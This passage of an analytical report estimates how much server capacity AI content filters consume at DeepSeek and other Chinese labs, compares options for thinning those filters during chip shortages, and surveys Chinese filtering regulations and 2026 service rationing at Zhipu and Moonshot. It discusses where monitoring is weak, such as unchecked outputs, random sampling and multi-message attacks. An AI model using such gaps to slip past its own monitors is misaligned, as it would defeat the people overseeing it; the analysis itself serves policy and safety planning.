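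An H800 peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Real programs run slower than that, so the estimate uses 40% of the peak, or 396 trillion. A server with eight chips then performs 3.17 quadrillion operations a second. The guard model needs 71.9 quadrillion, which would take about 23 servers, or 10% of the fleet.

The table repeats the calculation for the three sizes of Qwen3Guard. In the last column, the guard keeps its own cache and processes only the 434 billion new tokens (266 billion input and 168 billion output).

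| Guard size | Servers, reading all text | Servers, reading only new text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 3.4 (1.5% of the fleet) | 1.9 (0.8%) |
| 4 billion | 22.7 (10%) | 12.7 (5.6%) |
| 8 billion | 45.4 (20%) | 25.4 (11.2%) |

The 40% is the least certain number here. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so when a server processed 32,200 tokens a second, each of its chips was performing about 298 trillion useful operations a second. The SGLang Team's test implies about 484 trillion. The assumed 396 trillion lies between the two, but the comparison is rough. V3 does most of its arithmetic at 8-bit precision, which is faster, but it also loses time passing data between servers, which a small guard wouldn't have to do. If the 4B guard only matched V3's 298 trillion, it would need 30 servers to read everything, not 23.

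Two operations per parameter is also a little low, because it leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. In conversations of about 5,000 tokens, this could add a third to the 4B guard's work and nearly double the smallest guard's. But running the guard at 8-bit precision, as DeepSeek does with V3, could cut the number of servers by up to half.

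### V3 as the reviewer

DeepSeek's published filter instead uses a keyword list to pick out some exchanges for V3 to review. DeepSeek didn't give the number of requests per day, which is needed to estimate how much server capacity the filter uses. But it did say that the cache held an average of 4,989 tokens when the models wrote each token, which is enough for a rough figure.

While a model writes, its cache holds the whole input and, on average, half of the output. There were 3.62 input tokens for every output token. If all requests had the same length, with *O* output tokens each, then

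3.62*O* + 0.5*O* = 4,989

which gives about 1,210 output tokens and 4,380 input tokens per request, and 139 million requests a day. Real requests vary in length, and long ones weigh more heavily in DeepSeek's average, so the true number of requests was probably higher and the typical request shorter.

About 1,915 of the 4,380 input tokens were new. Suppose V3 reads those and the 1,210 output tokens, about 3,130 in total, and then writes a 200-token analysis and verdict. At DeepSeek's speeds, reading takes one server 0.097 seconds and writing takes 0.014, for a total of 0.111 server-seconds per review.

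That assumes the server caches the standing instructions, which are about 1,000 tokens long. If it reprocesses them each time, a review takes 0.142 server-seconds. V3 and R1 take almost the same time (0.141) to answer an average request, so without the cache, the reviews' share of the fleet would about equal the share of chats that the keyword list flags.

The table assumes three values for that share.

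| Chats flagged | Servers, instructions cached | Servers, instructions reread |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8 (0.8% of the fleet) | 2.3 (1%) |
| 5% | 8.9 (3.9%) | 11.4 (5%) |
| 20% | 35.5 (15.7%) | 45.5 (20%) |

These figures may be too high, because R1's chain of thought counts as output and the review prompt in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* has no separate field for it. If V3 receives only the final answer, it processes much less text. DeepSeek also doesn't say whether its published totals include the reviews. If they do, some of the 227 servers were already running them.

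Using V3 to review the chats that a keyword list flags takes fewer servers than running a 4B guard on all new text, provided the list flags less than about 7% of chats. To need as few servers as the 0.6B guard, the list would have to flag only about 1%.

### Cached text, memory and busy hours

Cached input matters far more now than it did in early 2025. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that in December 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips. DeepSeek also said that requests to its live service averaged 98,440 input tokens, of which 97.2% came from the cache, according to 凤凰网科技. That leaves about 2,760 new tokens per request.

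A guard without a cache would have to read all 98,440 tokens, nearly 36 times as many as one with a cache. For a 4B guard, that takes as much arithmetic as a model with 143 billion active parameters would need for the new text alone, and V3 has 37 billion. Such a guard could easily use more computing power than the model it was watching, so at these lengths a lab has to give its guard a cache or show it only the latest part of the conversation. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* that the December figures cover only two hours. Inputs this long also probably come mostly from agents, not people chatting.

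Cache memory can be a tighter limit than arithmetic for a streaming guard. In February 2025, DeepSeek's models wrote at 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user, which means that about 93,000 answers were in progress at any moment. At 4,989 tokens of context per answer, a guard following all of them would have to hold about 460 million tokens in memory. *Who Pays for the KV Cache?* (2026) describes a test in which one 80-gigabyte H100, running a model with seven billion parameters, had room for 995,296 tokens. At that rate, the guard would need about 464 chips, or 58 servers, compared with 22 servers for its arithmetic alone.

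Small guards take up this much memory because they cache a lot of data per token. The seven-billion-parameter model in that test stores about 57 kilobytes per token. A model like V3 has nearly a hundred times as many parameters but stores only 70 kilobytes, according to *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026). DeepSeek has since compressed its caches much further. *RoofLang* (2026) puts a 64,000-token request to V4 Flash at 0.192 gibibytes, or about three kilobytes per token. The 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3Guard are built on Qwen3 models that need about two and a half times as much per token as the model in the H100 test, so a streaming version of either would need even more memory.

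A lab can avoid most of this by checking each answer once, when it is finished, so that the guard holds a conversation in memory only while processing it. The lab could also leave out the earlier turns, which would roughly halve the streaming guard's memory use, but the guard might then miss an attack spread over several messages.

Busy hours raise all the server counts by about 23%, the gap between DeepSeek's average of 227 servers and its peak of 278. The time of day matters even more because it determines which work a filter displaces. DeepSeek said that it used all its nodes to serve users when daytime load was high and moved some to research and training at night. A filter therefore takes capacity from customers during busy daytime hours and delays research or training at night.

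Traffic has also grown, so the server counts above are out of date. 第一财经 reported in November 2026 that DeepSeek Harness, one of the company's products, used 92 trillion tokens a day, almost 120 times the 2025 total. The percentages may be closer to the present, but they depend on the main model. The same guard takes a larger share beside a light model such as V4.1 Flash than beside V3.

### Whether scarcity makes it worth cutting the filter

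The economic argument for cutting the filter starts from the revenue its servers could otherwise bring in. DeepSeek valued the rent of an H800 at $2 an hour, or $384 a day for an eight-GPU server. It also calculated that charging R1's prices for every token would have brought in $562,027 that day, or about $2,480 per server. The filter therefore costs a lab with spare servers only the rent, but costs a lab that is turning away paying customers up to six and a half times as much. For a 4B guard reading only new text, that is about $4,900 a day for the first lab and up to about $31,500 for the second.

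DeepSeek actually earned much less, because the app was free, V3 was cheaper than R1 and prices fell at night. The argument is therefore weaker for a lab with many free users, who are the obvious ones to limit first, as DeepSeek did in November 2026. But paid capacity is still valuable. DeepSeek put its revenue on the Ascend chips at about 118 yuan per card per hour, even at off-peak prices.

Queues strengthen the case for cutting safeguard checks. In the simplest textbook model, the average wait is proportional to *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of capacity in use. At 95% use, adding 1.5% more work makes the wait about 40% longer. Adding 3.9%, the estimate for V3's reviews with 5% of chats flagged, makes it four times as long. A fleet of hundreds of servers copes better than this model suggests, because a request can go to whichever server is free. Still, a filter whose load seems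 trivial on an average day can noticeably lengthen waits in the busiest hour.

The main argument against switching off a filter is that it would relieve the shortage only briefly. Traffic to V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter almost quadrupled in the eight weeks before DeepSeek limited its free users. At that pace, new traffic would fill the capacity freed by switching off a filter with a 10% overhead in four days. For the smallest guard, with an overhead of 1.5%, it would take about 15 hours. A lab growing that fast has to find more chips or limit its users whether or not it keeps its filter.

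It would also give up a lot of protection. DeepSeek tested its filter by combining its safety questions with jailbreak instructions from a collection of 2,232. The filter cut the share of unsafe answers from 85.9% to 4.3% for R1 and from 36.4% to 2.3% for V3. Much of the improvement came from blanket refusal, since R1's service refused 87.3% of these prompts, but few of them deserved an answer. If 5% of ordinary chats contain a listed word, DeepSeek needs about nine servers to provide this protection.

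The numbers give little support to the common argument that filters save as much server time as they use by stopping requests before the main model runs. A 4B guard that reads only the new part of each prompt uses about 0.005 server-seconds per request, and blocking a request saves at most the 0.141 server-seconds that answering it would take. The guard therefore has to block at least 3.4% of all requests to break even. The break-even rate is about 0.5% for the 0.6B guard and 6.9% for the 8B guard.

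Few services are likely to block that much. Anthropic's narrow weapons filter flagged 0.05% of traffic, and DeepSeek's API blocked only 1.9% of prompts in an audit that deliberately asked about censored subjects. Blocking a request also often saves less than 0.141 server-seconds. The main model would have refused some of these requests in a few words. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an arrangement in which the guard and the main model receive the prompt at the same time. Blocking a request then saves only the work of generating the answer, so the 4B guard has to block about 6% of requests to break even. DeepSeek's reviews save no server time because they start after the answer is complete.

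Scarce capacity is therefore a reasonable motive for replacing an 8B guard that reads everything, since that guard could take a fifth of the fleet, but a poor reason to drop a small guard or a selective keyword gate. A lab with a large guard would do better to try adding a cache or running the guard at 8-bit precision before replacing it, because either can reduce the load without weakening the guard.

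### Ways to thin a filter

If that isn't enough, a lab can scale back the filter in several ways. The table shows roughly what each would save on DeepSeek's 2025 fleet. Except in the last row, savings are measured against a 4B guard that reads all new text and uses 12.7 servers.

| Change | Servers saved | What the filter would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Install a 0.6B guard | 11 | More harmful content, especially in less common languages |
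| Check prompts only | 5 | Harmful answers to innocent-looking prompts |
| Check one exchange in ten | 11 | Nine-tenths of the harmful exchanges it would have caught |
| Review everything at night | None over the day, about 16 at the peak | Nothing in principle, but users have already read the answers |
| Narrow the keyword list, from 5% of chats flagged to 1% | 7 | Exchanges whose only listed words are the deleted ones |

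Switching to a smaller guard model saves as much serving capacity as checking only one exchange in ten, and it misses much less harmful content. In Alibaba's tests, the 0.6B model was only a few points less accurate than the 4B one in Chinese and English. For a lab whose users mostly write in those languages, the smaller model is probably the best of these options.

Checking only prompts saves little computing capacity, because most of the new text is input. It also removes the output check, which in Anthropic's tests stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier.

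Checking a random one in ten exchanges is nearly useless for blocking attacks, because nine in ten attempts go unchecked and anyone who is blocked can ask again. It is better at finding people who keep trying. If the service recognises every attack it checks, someone who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of being caught at least once. The lab could then close the account, although by then the person would probably have the answers.

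Delaying the review takes the same amount of computation but moves it to hours when DeepSeek would otherwise use the servers for research. OpenAI already reviews some content after the user has received it. A delay of hours is acceptable for finding repeat offenders but much worse when a user asks about suicide, because the first answer may matter most.

Narrowing the keyword list is the easiest change for DeepSeek, because it requires no new model or change to the serving software. If DeepSeek keeps records of past reviews, it could use them to identify which words it could remove with little loss of protection.

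## What Chinese rules require of filters

Chinese rules require a lab that serves the Chinese public to check users' messages and stop banned content, which limits how much it can reduce its filtering. These duties come from a 2023 regulation, a technical standard that took effect in November 2025, and a 2026 regulation on companion chatbots. The Cybersecurity Law sets the heaviest fines.

### The 2023 regulation

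The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures on generative AI with six other government bodies, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full English text under the title *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, retrain the model to correct the problem, and report to the authorities. If the provider discovers that a user is using the service for illegal activity, it must take measures such as warning the user or limiting or suspending the service, keep the records, and report the activity.

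The article doesn't mention filters, and the provider's duty begins only when it discovers something. Taken alone, that duty would favour a lab that looked less carefully. But Article 9 makes providers responsible as the producers of the content, so a lab probably couldn't defend itself by saying it hadn't noticed.

Article 13 requires providers to offer a safe, stable and sustained service. A lab short of chips must therefore keep its service running as well as keep banned content out of it. The article doesn't define "stable", and nothing in the regulation expressly forbids quotas like those DeepSeek introduced in November 2026.

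The regulator's main power over labs comes from Article 17, which requires any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, 302 generative AI services had completed registration by the end of 2024. Another 105 applications, which used an already registered model through an API or otherwise, had registered with local offices instead.

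### The technical standard

Most of the detail on filtering is in a standard. TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, released the first version, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024. The authorities issued its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the first as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and the second as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Zhipu helped draft the first version, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud helped draft the second.

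The table compares the provisions that matter most for filters, with clause numbers in brackets.

| Subject | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users' input | Check it in all conversations (6b), using keywords, classifiers and other means (7g) | Check it using keywords, classifiers and other means (6.5a), and monitor it for attacks on the model (5.3a) |
| Repeat offenders | Act after three violations in a row or five in a day, for example by suspending service (7g) | Set and announce limits, then act in the same way (6.5a) |
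| Monitoring staff | Enough for the size of the service (7g) | The same (6.5b) |
| Keyword list | Must be comprehensive; 10,000 words and weekly updates recommended (8.1) | 10,000 words and weekly updates, in an appendix "for reference" (B.1.1) |
| The model's own output | At least 90% of sampled answers free of 31 listed risks (9.3) | The same (5.2a) |

In the 2024 document, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Failing to follow a recommendation doesn't affect the overall assessment result (9.1). The 10,000-word figure was therefore only a recommendation, as were the minimums for each category, which add up to 2,500 words.

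The entire 2025 standard is formally a recommendation, as the "T" in GB/T indicates. A lab can't safely ignore it, though, since one of its stated purposes is to support filing and testing. *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, includes a blocklist of at least 10,000 terms among the core requirements for filing, so a lab that wants approval probably needs one. CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given the fierce competition and rapid model releases in China's AI industry.

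For models that run on a lab's servers, neither version explicitly requires an output filter. The 2025 standard requires a keyword check on generated text when the model runs on the user's device (6.7b). For other services, the 90% test applies to the model's original output, before any other processing, so a lab has to pass the test by training the model. R1's results in DeepSeek's own safety tests don't show whether it would pass, because those tests used different questions and grading.

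A lab can meet the input requirement with very little computing power. The standard lists keywords and classifiers as detection methods but sets no minimum size or accuracy for a classifier. DeepSeek's keyword list alone seems to satisfy much of the requirement without using any AI chips.

The standard also requires a service to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce banned content, and to answer all others (5.2d). In the reference test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, which include ordinary questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A lab that blocked every message containing a listed word to save computing power, instead of having a model review the matches, would go against clause 5.2d.

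The 2024 document left room for filters that need less computing power, because a provider could use measures other than the prescribed ones if it explained them in detail and proved that they had the same safety effect (9.1b). The provider also had to assess whether its supply of chips and computing power was continuous and stable (7e), a requirement that the 2025 standard leaves out. Neither version allows a provider to suspend its checks during a shortage.

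### Companion chatbots

A regulation on "human-like interaction services" added run-time duties on 15 July 2026. It covers services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Article 2 excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless they involve such interaction. The article numbers here follow the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text.

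Article 10 requires providers to deploy and use their safety measures at the same time as the service's functions. Of these rules, it is the clearest obstacle to switching off a filter in busy hours while the chatbot keeps running. Article 9 requires providers to have technical measures and staff for managing content, suited to the service's type, size and users.

Article 13 is probably the hardest rule for a filter to meet. The provider must recognise extreme emotional swings promptly and respond with calming messages that encourage the user to seek help. If the user is clearly at risk of suicide or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. A keyword list would miss many people in distress, so the provider probably needs a language model that follows the conversation. Because the provider must act promptly, it also can't delay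 the check until night, when chips are free.

Other duties take almost no computation. Article 18, for instance, requires the provider to remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use, which needs only a timer. The provider must also show a prominent notice that the content is AI-generated when a user seems to be becoming dependent, but this requires some way to detect dependence.

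Providers must submit a safety assessment when they launch a companion service, add companion features, or reach either one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users (Article 22). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives output filtering as an example of how providers could comply with the content bans. Where no other law sets a penalty, Article 30 allows fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations, and up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health.

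General assistants such as DeepSeek's app and Kimi are probably outside this regulation if they only answer questions and help with work. But people also confide in general chatbots, and the regulation doesn't specify how much of that would bring a service under it.

### One lab with three products

Under Article 2, the Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so coverage depends on where the users are, not where the lab or its servers are. The table applies this test to three products from a hypothetical Chinese lab: a general chat app for the mainland public, an API sold only to customers abroad, and published model weights.

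| Duty | Chat app in mainland China | API sold only abroad | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, remove and report illegal content (Interim Measures, Art. 14) | Yes | No | Falls on anyone who uses them to run a public service in mainland China |
| Security assessment and filing (Art. 17) | Yes, if it could influence public opinion | No | As above |
| Input checks, action on repeat offenders, monitoring staff (GB/T 45654, 6.5) | Recommended, and probably expected at filing | No | As above |
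| Detecting users in crisis (human-like interaction rules, Art. 13) | Only if it offers emotional companionship | Probably not | Falls on anyone who uses them to run a companion service in mainland China |

These duties do not apply to the foreign API because the lab does not sell it to the public in mainland China. They would apply if it did, because Article 22 counts an API as a way of providing a service. A Chinese company that uses a model only for its own internal work is also exempt. This distinction between public and internal use probably explains why DeepSeek requires developers with public services to turn on its stronger API check but lets private users leave it off.

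The entries for published weights are less certain, because Article 2 doesn't mention them. A lab that publishes weights isn't generating content for anyone, so the duties seem to fall on whoever runs the model as a service. The 2024 document required services built on another company's model to use a filed model (6a), which gave labs a reason to file models they wanted Chinese companies to adopt. The 2025 standard has no such clause.

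Chinese filtering rules therefore give a lab little reason to use chips to filter its foreign API traffic. The lab may still filter it because foreign customers want a filter, or because running one system for everybody is simpler.

### Penalties

The Interim Measures leave most penalties to other laws (Article 21). If those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning or order corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make the corrections or the case is serious.

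Article 69 of China's Cybersecurity Law covers failure to stop, remove or report prohibited content, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. An amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026, the first since the law came into force in 2017, increased the law's penalties, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Jiang (2025), in *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision*, reports a basic fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, rising to between 2 and 10 million yuan for "particularly severe" consequences, with up to 1 million for the individuals responsible. Between these two levels, a company that refuses to correct the problem, or whose case is serious, faces a fine of up to 2 million yuan, according to CTILS's *China's CSL Amendment*. Regulators can also close the service or revoke the company's business licence.

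The fines are small compared with what a filter could cost a busy lab. A 4B guard reading only new text would cost DeepSeek up to about $31,500 a day in lost revenue at its 2025 traffic. The largest basic fine, about $70,000, equals a little over two days of that lost revenue, and the 10 million yuan maximum equals about 44 days. A lab that considered only the fines might risk running without a filter, but losing its whole Chinese service would far outweigh any savings.

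Regulators act against services with no moderation, though the known penalties for small operators are mild. MLex, a news service on regulation, describes a website whose AI chat function produced banned material because the operator hadn't set up the required moderation. Regulators gave the responsible staff a formal warning and the company a deadline to fix the problem. In March 2026, the internet regulator in Wuxi summoned a company that had not registered its AI application or carried out safety evaluations, according to MLex's *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026).

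The large labs are under scrutiny too. On 6 July 2026, the CAC announced the first results of an investigation into AI applications, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation*. The investigation involved Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Xiyu, the company behind MiniMax, but that doesn't mean that any of them broke the rules or received a penalty.

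In a nationwide campaign against harmful AI-generated content, Chinese authorities removed or penalised more than 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps, according to the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026). Those totals are weak evidence about chatbot filters, since posts and accounts mostly concern social media platforms.

Regulators may worry less about an occasional bad answer in a private chat than about a post that spreads. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, suggest this is one reason the rules eased slightly over the preceding two years. If they are right, regulators would probably tolerate a filter that missed a little more, but not one that failed their own questions.

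### Buying compliance

Filing costs a large lab little but can be a serious obstacle for a small one. A ChinaTalk writer posed as a student founder who had adapted one of Alibaba's Qwen models and asked vendors on Taobao, a shopping site, for help with filing. They quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000). One promised to write the documents in 15 working days and refund the fee if the application failed. The vendors handle the paperwork, but the customer still has to make the model safe enough to pass.

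The safety report is more than 100 pages long, and review typically takes two to five months. A rejected company may have to start again, which could delay its launch by up to a year. Many local governments give grants, including subsidies for computing power, only to companies that have filed, so a lab short of chips may have another reason to stay in good standing.

Larger suppliers sell the filters as well as the paperwork. RealAI offers content filtering, attack testing and monitoring after launch, and BotSmart uses its own model to evaluate other models' output. Baidu, ByteDance and NetEase have similar businesses. RealAI and a NetEase company also helped draft the GB/T 45654 standard.

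BotSmart claims that China's AI safety market was over 89 billion yuan in 2024 and could reach 242 billion by 2028. ChinaTalk considers these numbers inflated. BotSmart also gives an annual growth rate of 22.3%, but growing from 89 to 242 billion in four years would require about 28% a year.

Alibaba Cloud's prices give a better idea of what run-time filtering costs a buyer. It charges $8 per 10,000 calls, so a startup that checked the prompt and answer in 10,000 exchanges a day would pay $16 a day, or about $5,800 a year, which is similar to the one-off price of help with filing. At that list price, a single check on each of DeepSeek's estimated 139 million daily requests in early 2025 would have cost about $111,000 a day. Renting servers to run a guard of the same size would have cost DeepSeek about $4,900 a day. Large labs therefore have good reason to run their own filters, but in a shortage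 those filters use chips that could otherwise serve customers.

### Weapons and cyberattacks

The standard's 31 risks are mainly political, social and commercial. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven infringe other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

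None of the 31 risks specifically covers help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Section 4 of the 2024 document told providers to pay attention to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but it attached no test questions or keywords to that instruction. The 2025 standard doesn't mention either danger. Its clause on malicious input (5.3a) covers attacks on the model, not the use of the model to attack other people's computers.

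A regulator could still treat instructions for a weapon as illegal content, because the list includes endangering national security, endangering other people's health and anything else the law prohibits. But those broad categories don't require a lab to look for dangerous biology or malicious code. The reference test calls for at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others, and a lab could write all of them without mentioning either subject.

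Enforcement seems to follow the same priorities. Singer and Sheehan report that the CAC's compliance audits focused strongly on whether models answered politically sensitive questions appropriately. ChinaTalk found that regulators rarely emphasise chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse, and that leading Chinese companies' poor results on tests of these risks had drawn little response.

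Labs have other reasons to work on these dangers. Singer and Sheehan report that sixteen Chinese companies announced safety commitments around the time of R1's release. Zhipu has publicly said that it uses NetEase to test models for dangerous capabilities before deployment. But this testing uses no serving capacity after launch, and a company can break a voluntary commitment without losing its filing.

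A Chinese lab short of chips risks its permission to operate if it drops its political filter, but Chinese rules give it little reason to build a filter for weapons or cyberattacks. How much serving capacity the additional filter would need depends on how the lab filters political content. If it already runs a guard model such as Qwen3Guard on every message, it can train that model to recognise more subjects with almost no extra computation per message. If it relies on a keyword list, a weapons classifier would add a new load to its chips, and the lab could easily postpone it during a shortage.

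## How Zhipu and Moonshot rationed service in 2026

Zhipu and Moonshot ran short of serving capacity in 2026 after releasing popular models. Zhipu limited sales of its coding subscription, raised prices and asked other companies for chips. Moonshot stopped selling new subscriptions for its Kimi chatbot. The companies' notices covered subscriptions and prices but not filters. But testers examined Moonshot's service during and soon after its shortage, so there is slightly more direct evidence about Moonshot's safeguards than about DeepSeek's in November.

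Moonshot had run short of capacity before. In June 2024, it was reportedly warning chatbot users that it might not have enough computing power at peak hours (Lim, 2024, *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services*). Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were telling corporate customers with heavy needs to wait in line, and Kuaishou, a livestreaming company, limited the number of people who could test its video generator. By 2026, coding agents had become a major source of the pressure on capacity.

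### Zhipu's coding plan

Zhipu sells the GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for using its GLM models in coding tools. After Zhipu released GLM-4.7, demand rose so fast that subscribers had errors and delays at busy times. On 21 January 2026, Zhipu announced that from 23 January it would cut daily sales of new subscriptions to 20% of the earlier level, according to Wallstreetcn's *Demand is too hot!* (2026). *Computing constraints force China's Zhipu to restrict sign-ups for AI coding service*, a news report on the same notice, adds that Zhipu promised to crack down on "malicious" use. Because the notice was about capacity, "malicious" more likely referred to resold or shared accounts than to requests for harmful content.

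The cap slowed traffic growth but didn't reduce traffic, because existing subscribers kept their full allowance and new ones still joined every day. Zhipu released GLM-5 on 12 February, and traffic surged within hours. The new model has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, up from 355 billion and 32 billion, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand*. Each token therefore takes about 25% more computation, and the weights fill more than twice as much memory.

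Zhipu raised its prices the same day. Li and Cash (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* that the coding plan went up by at least 30% for new subscribers. CnTechPost reported increases of 30% to 60% for the plan and 67% to 100% for the API.

On 16 February, Zhipu publicly appealed for "computing power partners", saying that users faced queues, delays and stuttering responses even though it had expanded its clusters of Chinese chips several times. It offered chipmakers access to its core technical interfaces so that they could help tune GLM-5 for their hardware. It also wanted companies with large pools of computing power to help it serve many users at once.

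On 21 February, Zhipu admitted that it had been unclear about its usage rules, had rolled out GLM-5 too slowly and had designed a poor upgrade process for existing subscribers (Lv and Zhang, *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*). It refunded coding plan users on 13 April (Caixin, *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services*, 2026).

The shortage seems to have become lasting. In its *Plan Update Announcement* (2026) of 30 July, Zhipu moved the coding plan to credits. According to the Chinese version, the credits depend on how many tokens a subscriber uses, and weekend use counts at the lower off-peak rate. Existing subscribers kept their old terms. Around the same time, Zhipu was considering designing its own chip because computing power was a growing constraint, according to Liu and Osawa's *China’s AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip*.

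### April's wider shortage

By spring, the problem had spread across the industry. Trivium China's *China's AI leaders warn of compute crunch* (2026) covered a 27 March panel where the heads of Zhipu and Moonshot spoke. In April, Caixin reported that API services at MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu had been overloaded or suspended, and that Moonshot had repeatedly restricted access to Kimi. MiniMax doesn't seem to have announced a formal cap like Zhipu's or said when its service problems ended.

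The larger companies also rationed service. Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package and kept only a premium one, which often sold out. Tencent Cloud and Baidu set periodic quotas for heavy users.

ByteDance went further and switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant over the Spring Festival holiday to save chips and prevent failures. A Chinese company will evidently disable part of a product when capacity is short, but a convenience feature is much easier to give up than a filter because regulators don't require convenience features.

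### Kimi K3 and the July pause

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on model design. That is 2.6 times as many as GLM-5 uses for each token.

Two days later, Moonshot suspended new consumer subscriptions. Its Chinese notice, which 北京商报's *Kimi致歉* (2026) reprinted in part, said requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its forecasts and were approaching the limit of its servers. Moonshot promised to put all its existing computing power into serving current subscribers and to leave their benefits unchanged. It said it would reopen subscriptions in stages as more capacity arrived.

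The pause applied to consumer plans. Developers could still use K3 through Moonshot's API, which was operating at the time, according to Shen (2026) in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. Shen also reports that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models. The shortage may also have slowed K3's answers, but a model of this size would be slow on limited hardware anyway.

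Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that Moonshot had probably failed to foresee how popular K3 would be. Su also called the model very demanding to run, according to ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026). A lab has little time during an unexpected surge to train and install a filter that needs less computing power, so if Moonshot had wanted to save capacity on its filter that weekend, it would probably have had to check fewer messages or switch something off.

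Moonshot doesn't seem to have announced that subscriptions had fully reopened. It said it would sell future subscribers its chat products and its coding service, Kimi Code, separately so that it could match computing power to each more precisely.

### What the labs disclose about their filters

Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax have disclosed that they filter content, but they have said far less than DeepSeek about how they do it. Most of the public information comes from messages that developers receive when the API blocks something.

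Moonshot AI's *Error codes* lists a "content_filter" error, which means that the service rejected a request as high risk. Either the user's input or the model's output can trigger it, so Moonshot filters both, using one program or two. The Kimi Code documentation lists the same rejection under "Blocked by model safety policy", so this filter or a similar one also covers coding traffic.

Zhipu's filter appears in a log from October 2024 that a developer posted on CSDN, a Chinese programming site. The developer was using GLM-4 to translate a text about foreign travellers in Xinjiang. Google's and Microsoft's services translated it, but Zhipu's API returned error 1301, which means the system detected possibly unsafe or sensitive content in the input or the generated text. The error data included the label "assistant", the usual name for the model's side of a conversation. Zhipu therefore seems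 to have been checking the model's output as well as users' input about 15 months before its coding plan ran short of capacity.

Zhipu also offers developers a separate moderation service for text, images, audio and video. According to the documentation, the service detects pornography, violence and illegal content and points out the offending passage. Zhipu may use the same classifiers in its own chat service, but the documentation doesn't describe this.

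MiniMax flags sensitive input and sensitive output in separate fields, with codes for the type of problem, according to the sample response for its M3 model in Cloudflare's developer documentation. None of these companies' error messages or fields shows whether a keyword list, a guard model or an activation probe made the decision, so they can't be used to estimate how much computing power the checks use.

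The companies' financial disclosures don't separate spending on filters from other costs. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Lv and Zhang cite overall losses from their prospectuses. Zhipu's adjusted loss grew from 97 million to 2.5 billion yuan over three years, and MiniMax lost about $1.3 billion over four. CnTechPost adds that Zhipu spent 1.595 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2025, more than eight times its revenue. A company losing money at that rate has a reason to save on everything, but these totals can't show whether it saved on filters. Moonshot was still preparing to list in July, according to Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026).

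Zhipu has made more public safety commitments than most of its Chinese competitors. subdepthtech (2025), a security blog, says it was the first of these companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of 2024 promises about assessing severe risks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 while outside security partners evaluated the model. During such a delay, a lab short of chips has to serve all of the model's traffic itself, because other companies can't host the model without the weights. Neither the commitments nor the evaluation shows how much of Zhipu's live traffic goes through a filter.

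There seems to be no public statement, leak or before-and-after test showing whether Zhipu or Moonshot cut, kept or strengthened its filters during these shortages.

### Tests of Kimi K3

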